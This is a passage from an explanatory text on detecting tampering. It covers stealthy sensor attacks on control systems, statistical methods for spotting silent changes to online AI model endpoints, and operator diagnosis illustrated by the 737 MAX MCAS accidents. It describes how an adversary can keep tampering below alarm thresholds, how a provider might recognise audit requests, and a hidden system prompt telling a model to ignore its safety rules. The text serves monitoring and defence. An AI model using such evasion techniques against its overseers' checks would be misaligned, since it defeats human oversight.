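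A defender can try to make the favourable assumption true by encrypting the sensor readings so that only the operator can read them, as Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli (2017) suggest in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems*. An adversary on the network could still send false readings, but he could not see the genuine ones to correct them. The operator must also keep the commands secret, since they contain the test signal. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* examines an adversary who knows the system and can see some of the commands and readings in real time, and proposes a more robust signal and detector. Encryption does not stop someone who warms the air around a thermometer, because he changes the reading before the sensor encrypts it and leaves the effect of the test signal intact.

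Another favourable case is a dishonest sensor in a machine that nobody is disturbing. In *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), the actuator, which carries out the commands, is honest and adds random values to them. The method for drawing these values is public, but the actuator keeps the values secret. A paper co-written by Kumar proves, for a system with one input and one output, that a malicious sensor cannot then significantly distort its readings without being detected, even if the system is noisy.

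The operator can try to hide part of the system's behaviour from an adversary who knows the system and can both disturb it and alter its readings. Weerakkody and colleagues propose attaching extra components, with their own sensors, whose response to the main system changes at random according to a secret sequence. In their simulation, an adversary disturbed the water tanks and tried to subtract his own influence from the readings. The alarm did not detect him if he knew the sequence, but detected him easily if he knew only how the operator had generated it. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the adversary has full knowledge of the system. The defence requires extra equipment, and the sequence has to stay secret.

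### Tampering hidden in the noise

Real systems are noisy, so an adversary can change the residual slightly while making the alarm go off hardly more often than before.

In the single-tank heater, a thermometer that constantly reads 1 degree too high shifts the residual by only 0.1 degrees. If a controller holds the displayed temperature at 10 degrees, the water is really at 9. To avoid a sudden jump in the residual, an adversary could let the error grow gradually. As long as he never shifts the residual by more than δ, the error can't exceed

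δ / (1 − 0.9) = 10δ.

A more sensitive alarm limits the damage an adversary can do even if the tampering is never detected, because he has to keep δ smaller to avoid setting it off too often. With a three-sigma limit, an error of 1 degree would raise the number of alarms from about four a day to nine, which an operator might put down to bad luck. The same error would set off a CUSUM with a threshold of 5 after about 40 minutes. To add only one CUSUM alarm a day to the usual three, the adversary would have to keep δ to about 0.02 degrees and the error to 0.2.

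There is no such limit if old errors do not decay. If the tank lost no heat, the 0.9 would become 1 and the formula's denominator would be zero. The adversary could shift the residual by 0.1 degrees every minute, and the reading would be wrong by 6 degrees after an hour and 12 degrees after two.

*Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* suggests measuring a system's resilience by the set of states and estimation errors an adversary can cause under such constraints. Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, give an exact test of whether the damage has a limit. They call an attack stealthy if it never changes the residual by more than some amount δ, and a system vulnerable if a stealthy attack can make the error in the operator's estimate of its state arbitrarily large. For any other system, they prove that the error stays below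 a constant times δ and show how to calculate the constant, which is 10 in the heater example. They also checked the bound in a simulation of a chemical process with eight states and ten sensor readings. A designer who knows the bound still has to judge whether an error of that size is dangerous.

Their simplest example has two states, which can stand for the speed and position of a vehicle, with a sensor for each. The outcome depends on what the adversary controls:

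| What the adversary controls | Change in the residual | Error in the estimated state |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors and the motor | None | Unlimited |
| The position sensor | Small | Unlimited |
| The speed sensor | Small | Limited |

If the position sensor gives false readings, the error can grow in small steps without ever conflicting with the speed readings, because a vehicle can travel at the same speed from any starting point. False speed readings soon conflict with accurate position readings, because a vehicle that had really moved faster would be further along. A designer who can protect only one sensor should therefore protect the position sensor.

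## Checking whether an online AI model has been changed

Someone who uses an AI model over the internet sends requests to an endpoint, an address on a company's servers, and gets answers back. The provider keeps the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and can change them or the software around them without telling her. Some providers also report token probabilities, but otherwise she has only the text of the answers to compare from one month to the next. That text varies even when nothing has changed, because a busy server adds numbers in a different order from a quiet one.

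A model's name doesn't show whether the model has been changed. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since its launch, all under the same name.

### Changes that took weeks to find

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. At first, the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

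The earliest bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some users got many bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in the answer to an English question. The last bug came from a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It could make the software drop the most probable token, but only at certain batch sizes, and it appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched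 on.

Anthropic's tests missed these problems for weeks. The results were noisy, and Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it could still complete a task successfully. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

Those faults were unintended, but the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has also been tampered with. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a Grok with an altered system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation). Citing posts on X, the paper reports that xAI's side blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

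Similar things happened in 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to its programming agent Claude Code made the agent worse between March and April:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten long waits.
- On 26 March it began deleting the model's earlier reasoning when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful.
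- On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions. A wider set of tests later showed a drop of 3 per cent on one evaluation.

The bug in the second change got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. None of the three changes affected the interface that other companies' programs use to call the model directly, so a customer who monitored only that interface would have found nothing wrong.

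Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports that in September the head of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, said the team had found and fixed several defects after complaints about the quality of the Astra model. Official notices do not always show whether a model has changed. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), the first notice of a problem on 27 October, gave no cause, and a customer could not tell from it whether the model's answers had changed or only slowed down.

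User complaints are also weak evidence that a model has changed. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, says they are often unfounded, though in the case he describes a botched upgrade had made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours. Users who suspect a change therefore need a way to test for it.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a statistical comparison between a sample of the endpoint's current answers and a sample from a reference, which can be a copy of the model that the user runs or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test checks whether the samples are compatible with *P* = *Q*, where *P* is the probability distribution of the reference's answers and *Q* is that of the endpoint's. Its power is the chance that it raises an alarm when *P* and *Q* differ.

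Comparing scores on a benchmark is simpler but less sensitive. Auditors usually run benchmarks of short answers at temperature zero, which checks only that the most probable token has stayed the same. Gao and colleagues compare whole texts instead. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token and call this their similarity. The test statistic is

*D* = (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new answer).

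Suppose answers are 50 tokens long, and two old answers to the same prompt match at 12 positions on average, as do two new ones. If an old and a new answer also match at 12, *D* is zero. If they match at only 9, *D* is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain a *D* of 6, the user pools the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *D*. She repeats this a thousand times and counts how many shuffles give 6 or more. If ten do, the *p*-value is 0.01, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one test in a hundred.

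In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared original models with versions that a provider might substitute. They used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers to each. Some substitutes were quantised, meaning that they stored their weights with fewer bits to save money, and others carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies a text as machine-written. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4 per cent. It did much worse when the only change was from 32 bits per number to 16. The test could also detect that a model had been trained further on computer code, because this changed how it continued Wikipedia articles, so a user does not always need a prompt related to the change.

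Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one differed from the original about as much as another company's model would have. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any measures that alter the distribution of answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this connection and state that no provider saw the results before publication. The results are too old to describe today's services, but they show that companies can offer noticeably different models under the same name.

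The test is expensive to run continuously, and its false alarms add up. A user who tests every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, an unchanged model would set off about 438 alarms in that time.

### Tracking token probabilities

An answer shows which token the model picked but not how likely the other tokens were. Chauvin and colleagues use log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the token probabilities), which some providers return on request. Of the 710 working endpoints they found on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, 164 (23 per cent) returned log-probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

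These numbers also fluctuate a little from one request to the next, so the user has to compare averages:

1. She sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output with its log-probabilities, and repeats this, for example ten times.
2. Later she does the same again.
3. If a token is missing from one of the lists, she gives it the lowest value in that list, because its probability cannot be higher than that.
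4. She averages each token's log-probability within each batch.
5. She takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the test statistic.
6. She shuffles the lists between the two batches many times and counts how often the statistic comes out at least as large.

With three tokens, the result might look like this:

| Token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
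|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.53 | 0.03 |
| B | −1.60 | −1.52 | 0.08 |
| C | −2.40 | −2.41 | 0.01 |

The statistic is 0.04. If the log-probabilities normally vary by only about 0.01, ten requests in each batch are enough to detect a change. The probability of token A has fallen from 60.7 to 58.9 per cent. A user who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 12,000 answers from each period for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall.

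Sending a model just the letter "x" can reveal a change in how it writes programs or gives medical advice. Further training or quantisation usually alters all the model's weights, which shifts its output probabilities for almost any input. Among 16 prompts that Chauvin and colleagues compared, the longest worked only slightly better than the shortest.

The TinyChange benchmark measures how sensitive a test is to changes in a model. It produces 58 altered versions of a model, with changes ranging from large to tiny. Each version is made by training the model further on between 1 and 512 example conversations, doing the same training with a lighter method called LoRA, deleting a fraction of the weights, or adding random noise to all of them. Five open models of up to 8 billion weights gave 290 altered versions. The test's score is the AUC, the chance that comparing the original with an altered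 version gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. A test that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect test scores 1.

| Method | AUC | 95 per cent interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |

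The costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices and one answer to each prompt per hour. Each test compares ten such rounds with ten others, so collecting a complete new batch every hour would cost ten times as much with any of the three methods. Log-probability tracking would still be about a thousand times cheaper than Model Equality Testing. It is less certain that it is more accurate than the algebra questions, because the intervals overlap. The difference is clearer for small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA training. One LoRA step changed a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training.

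Chauvin and colleagues sampled 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints from seven providers, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Of the 37, 34 involved open models, whose users might expect the weights to stay as published. Nobody has confirmed the changes. Two of the providers they asked did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

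This count used a cautious rule. It compared each day's samples with the previous day's and counted a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A statistic of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The 37 changes counted are therefore large, and the rule would have missed many changes of the size that the benchmark tests for. It would also miss a large change that a provider made in small daily steps.

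The method depends on the provider's cooperation. In September 2025, while the study was running, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models if they came through OpenRouter, but it still accepted direct requests. Most endpoints don't provide log-probabilities at all.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

A user who sees only text can recover much of this sensitivity by choosing her prompts well. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use "border inputs", which are prompts after which the model gives two tokens almost equal scores.

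A model turns scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If only two tokens matter and the score of the leading one is higher by a gap *g*, then at temperature *T* its probability is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)).

Dividing by a low temperature magnifies the gap. Suppose an update to the model shifts the gap by 0.05, widening it where the tokens were tied and narrowing it where one was ahead by 1:

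| Temperature | Gap before | Shares before | Gap after | Shares after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 / 50 | 0.05 | 51.2 / 48.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1 / 26.9 | 0.95 | 72.1 / 27.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 50 / 50 | 0.05 | 99.3 / 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 / 0 | 0.95 | 100 / 0 |

At temperature 1, the update changes the answers to both prompts only slightly, and it would take thousands of answers to see the difference. At 0.01, the answers to the tied prompt go from an even split between two tokens to nearly always the same token, which a user can see in a handful of answers. The answers to the other prompt show no visible change. Its second token had a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴ before the update and is still far too unlikely to ever appear afterward.

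The information that one answer carries about a small shift in the gap *g* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*². At a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) is always a quarter, so the information grows without limit as the temperature falls, from 0.25 at temperature 1 to 2,500 at temperature 0.01. If one token is ahead, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks roughly as e^(−*g*/*T*), much faster than 1/*T*² grows, so the information falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for any number of tokens and almost any direction in which the weights might move.

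To check whether a model has changed, a user needs a few prompts whose answers almost any small disturbance can alter. This is the opposite of the usual advice about predictability. For ordinary work, she wants prompts for which the model strongly favours one answer, because that answer survives small disturbances. The same stability also hides small changes in the model.

Exact ties between scores are common enough to find in practice, although they should be extremely rare because scores could take any value. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding and small variations between runs. Their procedure sends random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. A prompt that is equally likely to produce either of two answers has a three in four chance of being kept. The user then collects 50 answers to each of five kept prompts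 as a reference, and later checks the model by collecting three new answers to each.

Asking a single prompt three times would cause frequent false alarms, because an unchanged model that is evenly split between two tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. With five prompts, this will happen on all of them only about once in a thousand checks. Averaging over five prompts is therefore better than asking one prompt fifteen times.

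On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, border inputs reached an AUC of 0.90 with a full check every hour, at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. Border inputs still reached 0.87 when the only change was a single step of training. A full check every hour by log-probability tracking would cost about $1.40 a year, so a user who cannot see probabilities pays only about $0.80 more.

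Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints and found at least one on 78 per cent of them. The search failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it wrote. In an earlier trial they had monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI had announced one of these in its public list of changes, saying that from 29 January it would send requests for the model Mistral-7B to a newer model with twice as many weights. A customer who did not read the list would have gone on paying for the newer model under the old name.

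### Using a local copy or a fixed set of prompts

If a model's weights are public, a user can run her own copy and compare its answers with the endpoint's. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations and, for each, get one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the copy. They score every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens appears. If the endpoint runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's 100, so over many prompts its positions spread evenly. If the endpoint runs a cruder version that picks unlikely tokens more often, its scores cluster at one end.

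Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to an altered model from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. This average is not comparable with the AUC in the TinyChange experiments. For 4-bit versions of three models, it was between 0.39 and 0.64, better than Model Equality Testing for all three, though only slightly for one. For 8-bit versions of two of the models, it was about 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate. The test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. It might therefore have caught an alteration like those to Grok if that model's weights had been public.

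Both this test and Model Equality Testing compare distributions of answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks in which the provider and the auditor share the random seed used to pick tokens. Such checks can compare individual tokens, but an outside customer usually does not know the seed.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses the same prompts for every model and needs neither a copy of the model nor its output probabilities. It sends 800 short requests and converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have lists that are close together. These lists form the endpoint's fingerprint. Every few hours the system takes a new fingerprint and measures its distance from the first, using shuffles to show how much of the distance is due to chance.

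The system then combines the results over time in a way that allows for repeated testing. If nothing has changed, the combined score averages at most 1, so the probability that it reaches 20 by chance is at most one in twenty. A small but lasting change raises the score a little with each fingerprint, much as a CUSUM adds up small residuals. In trials, the system detected a different model, a newer version, different software and an 8-bit version at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

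Three of the four researchers belong to Project VAIL, which operates the system, and they report no false-alarm rate or cost. If each request used 20 tokens of input and 5 of output at the GPT-4.1 prices, a fingerprint every four hours would cost about $210 a year. The prompts keep working after a change, whereas a user of border inputs may have to look for new ones because the old ones no longer produce ties.

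| Method | What the user needs | Answers per check | Smallest changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and a reference sample | 250, of 50 tokens | Most quantised versions |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10, of one token | One step of training |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature zero, after a search for prompts | 15, of one token | One step of training, slightly less reliably |
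| Rank-based test | Text, and her own copy of the model | 100, of up to 30 tokens, and 10,000 from the copy | 4-bit versions and hidden prompts |
| Behavioural fingerprints | Text | 800, of a few tokens | A 0.1 change in temperature, after 18 checks |

### A monitoring routine

A company that uses an online model to read its invoices, for example, first has to choose where to monitor it. The test requests should go through the same product and account as the invoices, with the same settings, because the Claude Code changes of 2026 never reached customers who called the model directly. If the provider offers a dated version of the model, the company should use it. It should also keep the temperature exactly the same in every check, since Chauvin and colleagues found that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of zero than just above it.

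The company should then collect reference samples over a week, covering busy and quiet hours, so that it does not later mistake ordinary changes in server load for a new model. If the weights are public, it should also compare the endpoint with its own copy of the model once at the start, in case the provider was already serving an altered version. It should save the answers as well as the scores so that it can apply a better test later.

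For routine checks, log-probabilities are the best choice where the provider returns them, and border inputs where it does not. If the search for border inputs fails, or the company wants to compare several providers with the same prompts, fingerprints are worth their higher price. The cheaper methods check only the first token, so they would miss, for example, a change that makes the model end its answers sooner. An occasional comparison of longer texts can catch such changes.

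How often to check depends on how much damage a changed model could do before anybody noticed. The alarm threshold has to suit that frequency, because a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about one false alarm every three years with daily checks but nearly nine a year with hourly checks. The company can also wait for two alarms in a row before acting, which adds one interval of delay but avoids most false alarms from brief disturbances.

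If these checks raise an alarm, the company should run the model on a few hundred stored invoices with known answers. This is too expensive to do every hour, but it measures how well the model handles the company's own invoices. The most useful result is the compatibility score, which falls with every error the staff have no reason to expect.

If the company accepts the changed model, it has to collect a new reference. Stability Monitor does this automatically after each change. The company should also keep the original reference and compare the model with it about once a month, for the same reason as with the water heater's refitted model.

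### Causes, severity and rare inputs

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. In December 2025, Stability Monitor detected a change at a provider called Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The model's weights may have stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose such changes too, since anything that systematically affects the output can spoil a scientific result or an application. That is reasonable for a researcher who has to reproduce an experiment, but a company that only wants its invoices read correctly will consider many of these alarms false. Some endpoints also vary so much that it makes little sense to speak of a change. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found one where almost every new fingerprint counted as a change, while the model developer's own endpoint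 showed no changes.

The size of the test statistic is a poor guide to how serious a change is. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two versions' answers explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the difference between their scores on a programming test. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged one endpoint in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21 per cent of trials. Conversely, changing a few words in a system prompt may hardly affect the first token of a response but still make an agent do something harmful.

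A change that affects few requests is hard to detect with few tests. When the Claude routing bug affected 0.8 per cent of requests, a check of 15 requests had only about an 11 per cent chance of including an affected one, and one strange answer in 15 would rarely have set off an alarm. At 16 per cent, the chance of including at least one rises to 93 per cent. Both chances assume that each request is routed independently. Because the real system tended to send a user back to the same server, a monitor that started on a good server could have kept getting normal answers while other users got bad ones. Running the checks from several accounts reduces this risk.

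A dishonest provider may also recognise the tests and treat them differently from ordinary requests.

Even an honest provider can make a change that testing with the letter "x" will never reveal. If it adds a filter that sends only questions about medicines to another model, it will handle every other request as before. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a monitor that opened a new session for each check would have missed it every time. A user can add the rare cases she knows about to her stored tests, including a session left idle for more than an hour. If a change depends on an input nobody has thought of, her tests will detect it only if they happen to include that input.

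## Diagnosing a departure and taking over

An operator who notices that a machine has departed from its expected behaviour still has to work out what is wrong and correct it. Curry and Gai (1976), whose work Gawron reviews, divided the response to a failure into detection, identification and correction, and noted that people make errors in each. In the autopilot experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, for example, some pilots noticed a failure but blamed the wrong axis. Some disconnected the wrong axis, and others switched off the whole autopilot.

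### When the symptom is enough

Switching off the whole autopilot is probably the least dangerous of these mistakes because it removes the failed part, whichever part that was, though it gives the pilot more to do. In general, an operator can act on a symptom without knowing its cause if one action is safe for every likely cause.

Suppose the water heater's display shows 14 degrees above room temperature instead of 10. The heater may be stuck on, somebody may have turned up the dial, or the thermometer may be reading high. Turning the heater off is safe in each case, since the worst result is cold water. If the display shows 6 degrees, turning the heater up is right if it has lost power. But if the thermometer is reading 4 degrees low, turning the heater up until the display shows 10 will heat the water to 14. The operator therefore needs to know the cause before turning the heater up, though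 he could still safely turn it off.

Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, put the tasks of process plant operators in a similar order. Operators should first judge whether the plant needs to go into a safer state, such as standby or emergency shutdown. They should then consider whether other equipment can make up for the disturbance, and only after that look for its basic cause. Goodstein (1986), in *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants*, explains that nobody can write detailed instructions for an unforeseen situation. General instructions therefore tell operators how to bring the plant to a safe condition, usually by shutting it down. Operators may hesitate to follow them because a shutdown stops production and they take professional pride in keeping the plant running.

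How far a diagnosis has to go depends on its purpose. Rasmussen (1991), in *Diagnostic reasoning in action*, distinguishes diagnosing to explain, to compensate, to repair and to punish. An operator who wants to compensate for a weak pump only needs to know that the flow is low and that a spare pump works. A mechanic repairing the pump has to find the worn part, and only someone looking for a culprit needs to know whether the damage was deliberate.

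### Matching symptoms and tracing the structure

Rasmussen also distinguished two strategies for finding a fault. In a symptomatic search, the operator compares the symptoms with those of known faults. In a topographic search, he works through the system's structure, comparing each part with a template of normal operation until he finds where the departure begins. *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis* (Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and Kavuri, 2003) uses this distinction to classify diagnostic programs.

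Take a water tank with a meter on the inlet pipe, a level gauge and a meter on the outlet pipe. The higher the water, the faster it flows out, so the level settles where outflow equals inflow. An operator who matches symptoms might use this list, which gives the readings after the level has settled:

| Fault | Inflow | Level | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet partly blocked | normal | high | normal |
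| Supply valve too far open | high | high | high |
| Tank leaks | normal | low | low |

One day the inflow is normal, but the level and outflow are both high. The list has no row for this combination. An operator who traces the structure can still narrow down the fault, though he has never seen it before. The level is steady, yet more water is leaving the tank than the inlet meter records, so either water is entering after the meter, perhaps from a hose, or the meter reads low.

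Tracing requires knowing at least how the internal parts are connected, and having readings from points between them. Matching requires only a record of past faults and their symptoms, so it can be used on a system whose internals are hidden. It is also quick, but Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out that rules that aren't based on the underlying physics fail when a new condition arises. Customers who noticed strange answers from Claude in 2025 could describe the symptoms, but only Anthropic's engineers could trace them to a compiler.

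According to Rasmussen and Lind, experienced operators take a further shortcut by learning which readings usually go together and treating one or two convenient ones as signs of the plant's state. This works well until a fault changes how the plant behaves. For instance, an operator might judge the tank's level from the outflow meter because a fuller tank normally drains faster. If the outlet is partly blocked, the meter returns to normal even though the tank may be close to overflowing.

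### What Boeing expected of 737 MAX pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. A high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when nothing else was wrong.

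*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed this danger. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the control column becoming heavier, and that they would immediately counter the movement and recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure with its own procedure. In that procedure, pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric trim, and adjust the stabiliser by hand. According to the aviation magazine *Flying*, Boeing left out training on MCAS because it expected pilots to recognise a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser. Boeing also rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee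 Report*.

These expectations affected the design of the aircraft. Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would respond in time. The classification determined which safety requirements the supporting systems had to meet, so if the assumption was wrong, those requirements were too weak.

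Boeing did test the assumption with pilots in a simulator. But its engineers moved the stabiliser directly, at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have used, without simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore saw only some of the symptoms that the crews later faced:

| | In the simulator test | On the two accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the trouble | Stabiliser moved directly | One angle-of-attack sensor read far too high |
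| Column vibrating to warn of a stall | No | Yes, on the captain's side |
| Speed and altitude readings | No disagreement simulated | Left and right sides disagreed |
| Alerts for disagreeing speed and altitude | No | Yes |
| Stabiliser | Moved nose-down | Moved nose-down, and again about 5 seconds after the pilots had corrected it |

### What happened on three flights

The day before the first accident, a Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. The captain's column began vibrating as the nose lifted for take-off and continued for the whole flight. After countering several nose-down movements, the pilots noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the electric trim switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. He cut the power again and the crew continued with manual trim. Turning the switches back on had shown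 that the electric trim was causing the trouble, and the crew could learn this without knowing that MCAS existed.

On 29 October 2018, a different crew took off in that aircraft as flight 610, and the left sensor again read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. When the flaps were up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for 10 seconds. The pilots corrected it with the trim switches on the control column, and about 5 seconds later it moved again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, but the crew had never heard of it and so had no reason to leave them out. After the flaps came up again, the stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, but they did not fully correct the last few, and the aircraft crashed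 into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots' corrections kept the aircraft flying for several minutes, but they also made the failure look less like the runaway in Boeing's analysis, which was a continuous nose-down movement. The actual movement stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches, as if the switches had solved the problem.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, had more information. After the Lion Air accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, with instructions to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. The captain only partly corrected the first nose-down movement. He countered the second, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down when the crew discussed the switches and apparently set them to cutout. This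 stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim that could have raised the nose, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer in cutout. Five seconds later, the stabiliser moved nose-down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

Two of the three crews found the right switches, so Boeing's expectation was not absurd. But no crew used them at the first movement, and by the time the Ethiopian crew correctly diagnosed the problem, the aircraft was too badly out of trim for the diagnosis to be enough.

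A pilot matching symptoms to known faults had too many matches. The vibrating column suggested a stall, the airspeed and altitude alerts each had a checklist, and the moving stabiliser had another. The Lion Air crew that landed safely went through three checklists. A false reading from one sensor produced all these symptoms, but pilots could trace them to that cause only if they knew that the sensor was connected to the stabiliser. Before the first accident, Boeing had not told them about the function that connected the two. Knowing the usual inputs and outputs was clearly not enough in this case. Boeing could have made up for this gap in knowledge either by explaining the connection or by ensuring that one obvious action was safe whatever the cause.

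The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that when manufacturers count on pilots to respond immediately and correctly to a failure, they should examine all the alerts that could accompany it and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB said it left the analysis of the pilots' actions to the authorities investigating the two accidents.

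### Help with diagnosis

The NTSB compared these accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew recognise that the airspeed probes were blocked or work out which procedure to use. The NTSB therefore also recommended that the FAA develop standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which action is most urgent.

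Such a tool might have helped on the 737 MAX. In Kerstholt and Passenier's ship experiments, however, students took more wrong actions when the diagnosis was fully automatic than when they had to enter readings themselves. The students also dealt with problems one at a time. A cockpit crew facing four alerts may do the same and start with the wrong one.

A pilot may not have time to enter readings. In a slow process, a tool can prompt the operator to check the evidence before it gives a diagnosis. When seconds matter, it should present the urgent action first and the explanation once the aircraft is under control. The ship experiments used maritime students, so they are only indirect evidence about airline crews.

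### A time budget

Whether a person can take over in time depends on a simple sum:

detection delay + diagnosis time + action time < time to harm.

Each stage starts when the one before it ends, and the time to harm is measured from the start of the fault. The action time has to include the machine's response time, because a plant may take minutes to cool after somebody presses the right button. A designer also has to use the times of slow operators instead of the average.

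Beringer (1996), also summarised by Gawron, measured how long 29 pilots took to respond to autopilot malfunctions in a simulator. All had at least 300 hours of flight time.

| Malfunction | Response time |
|---|---|
| Abrupt roll, 6 degrees per second | 11.8 to 53.8 seconds |
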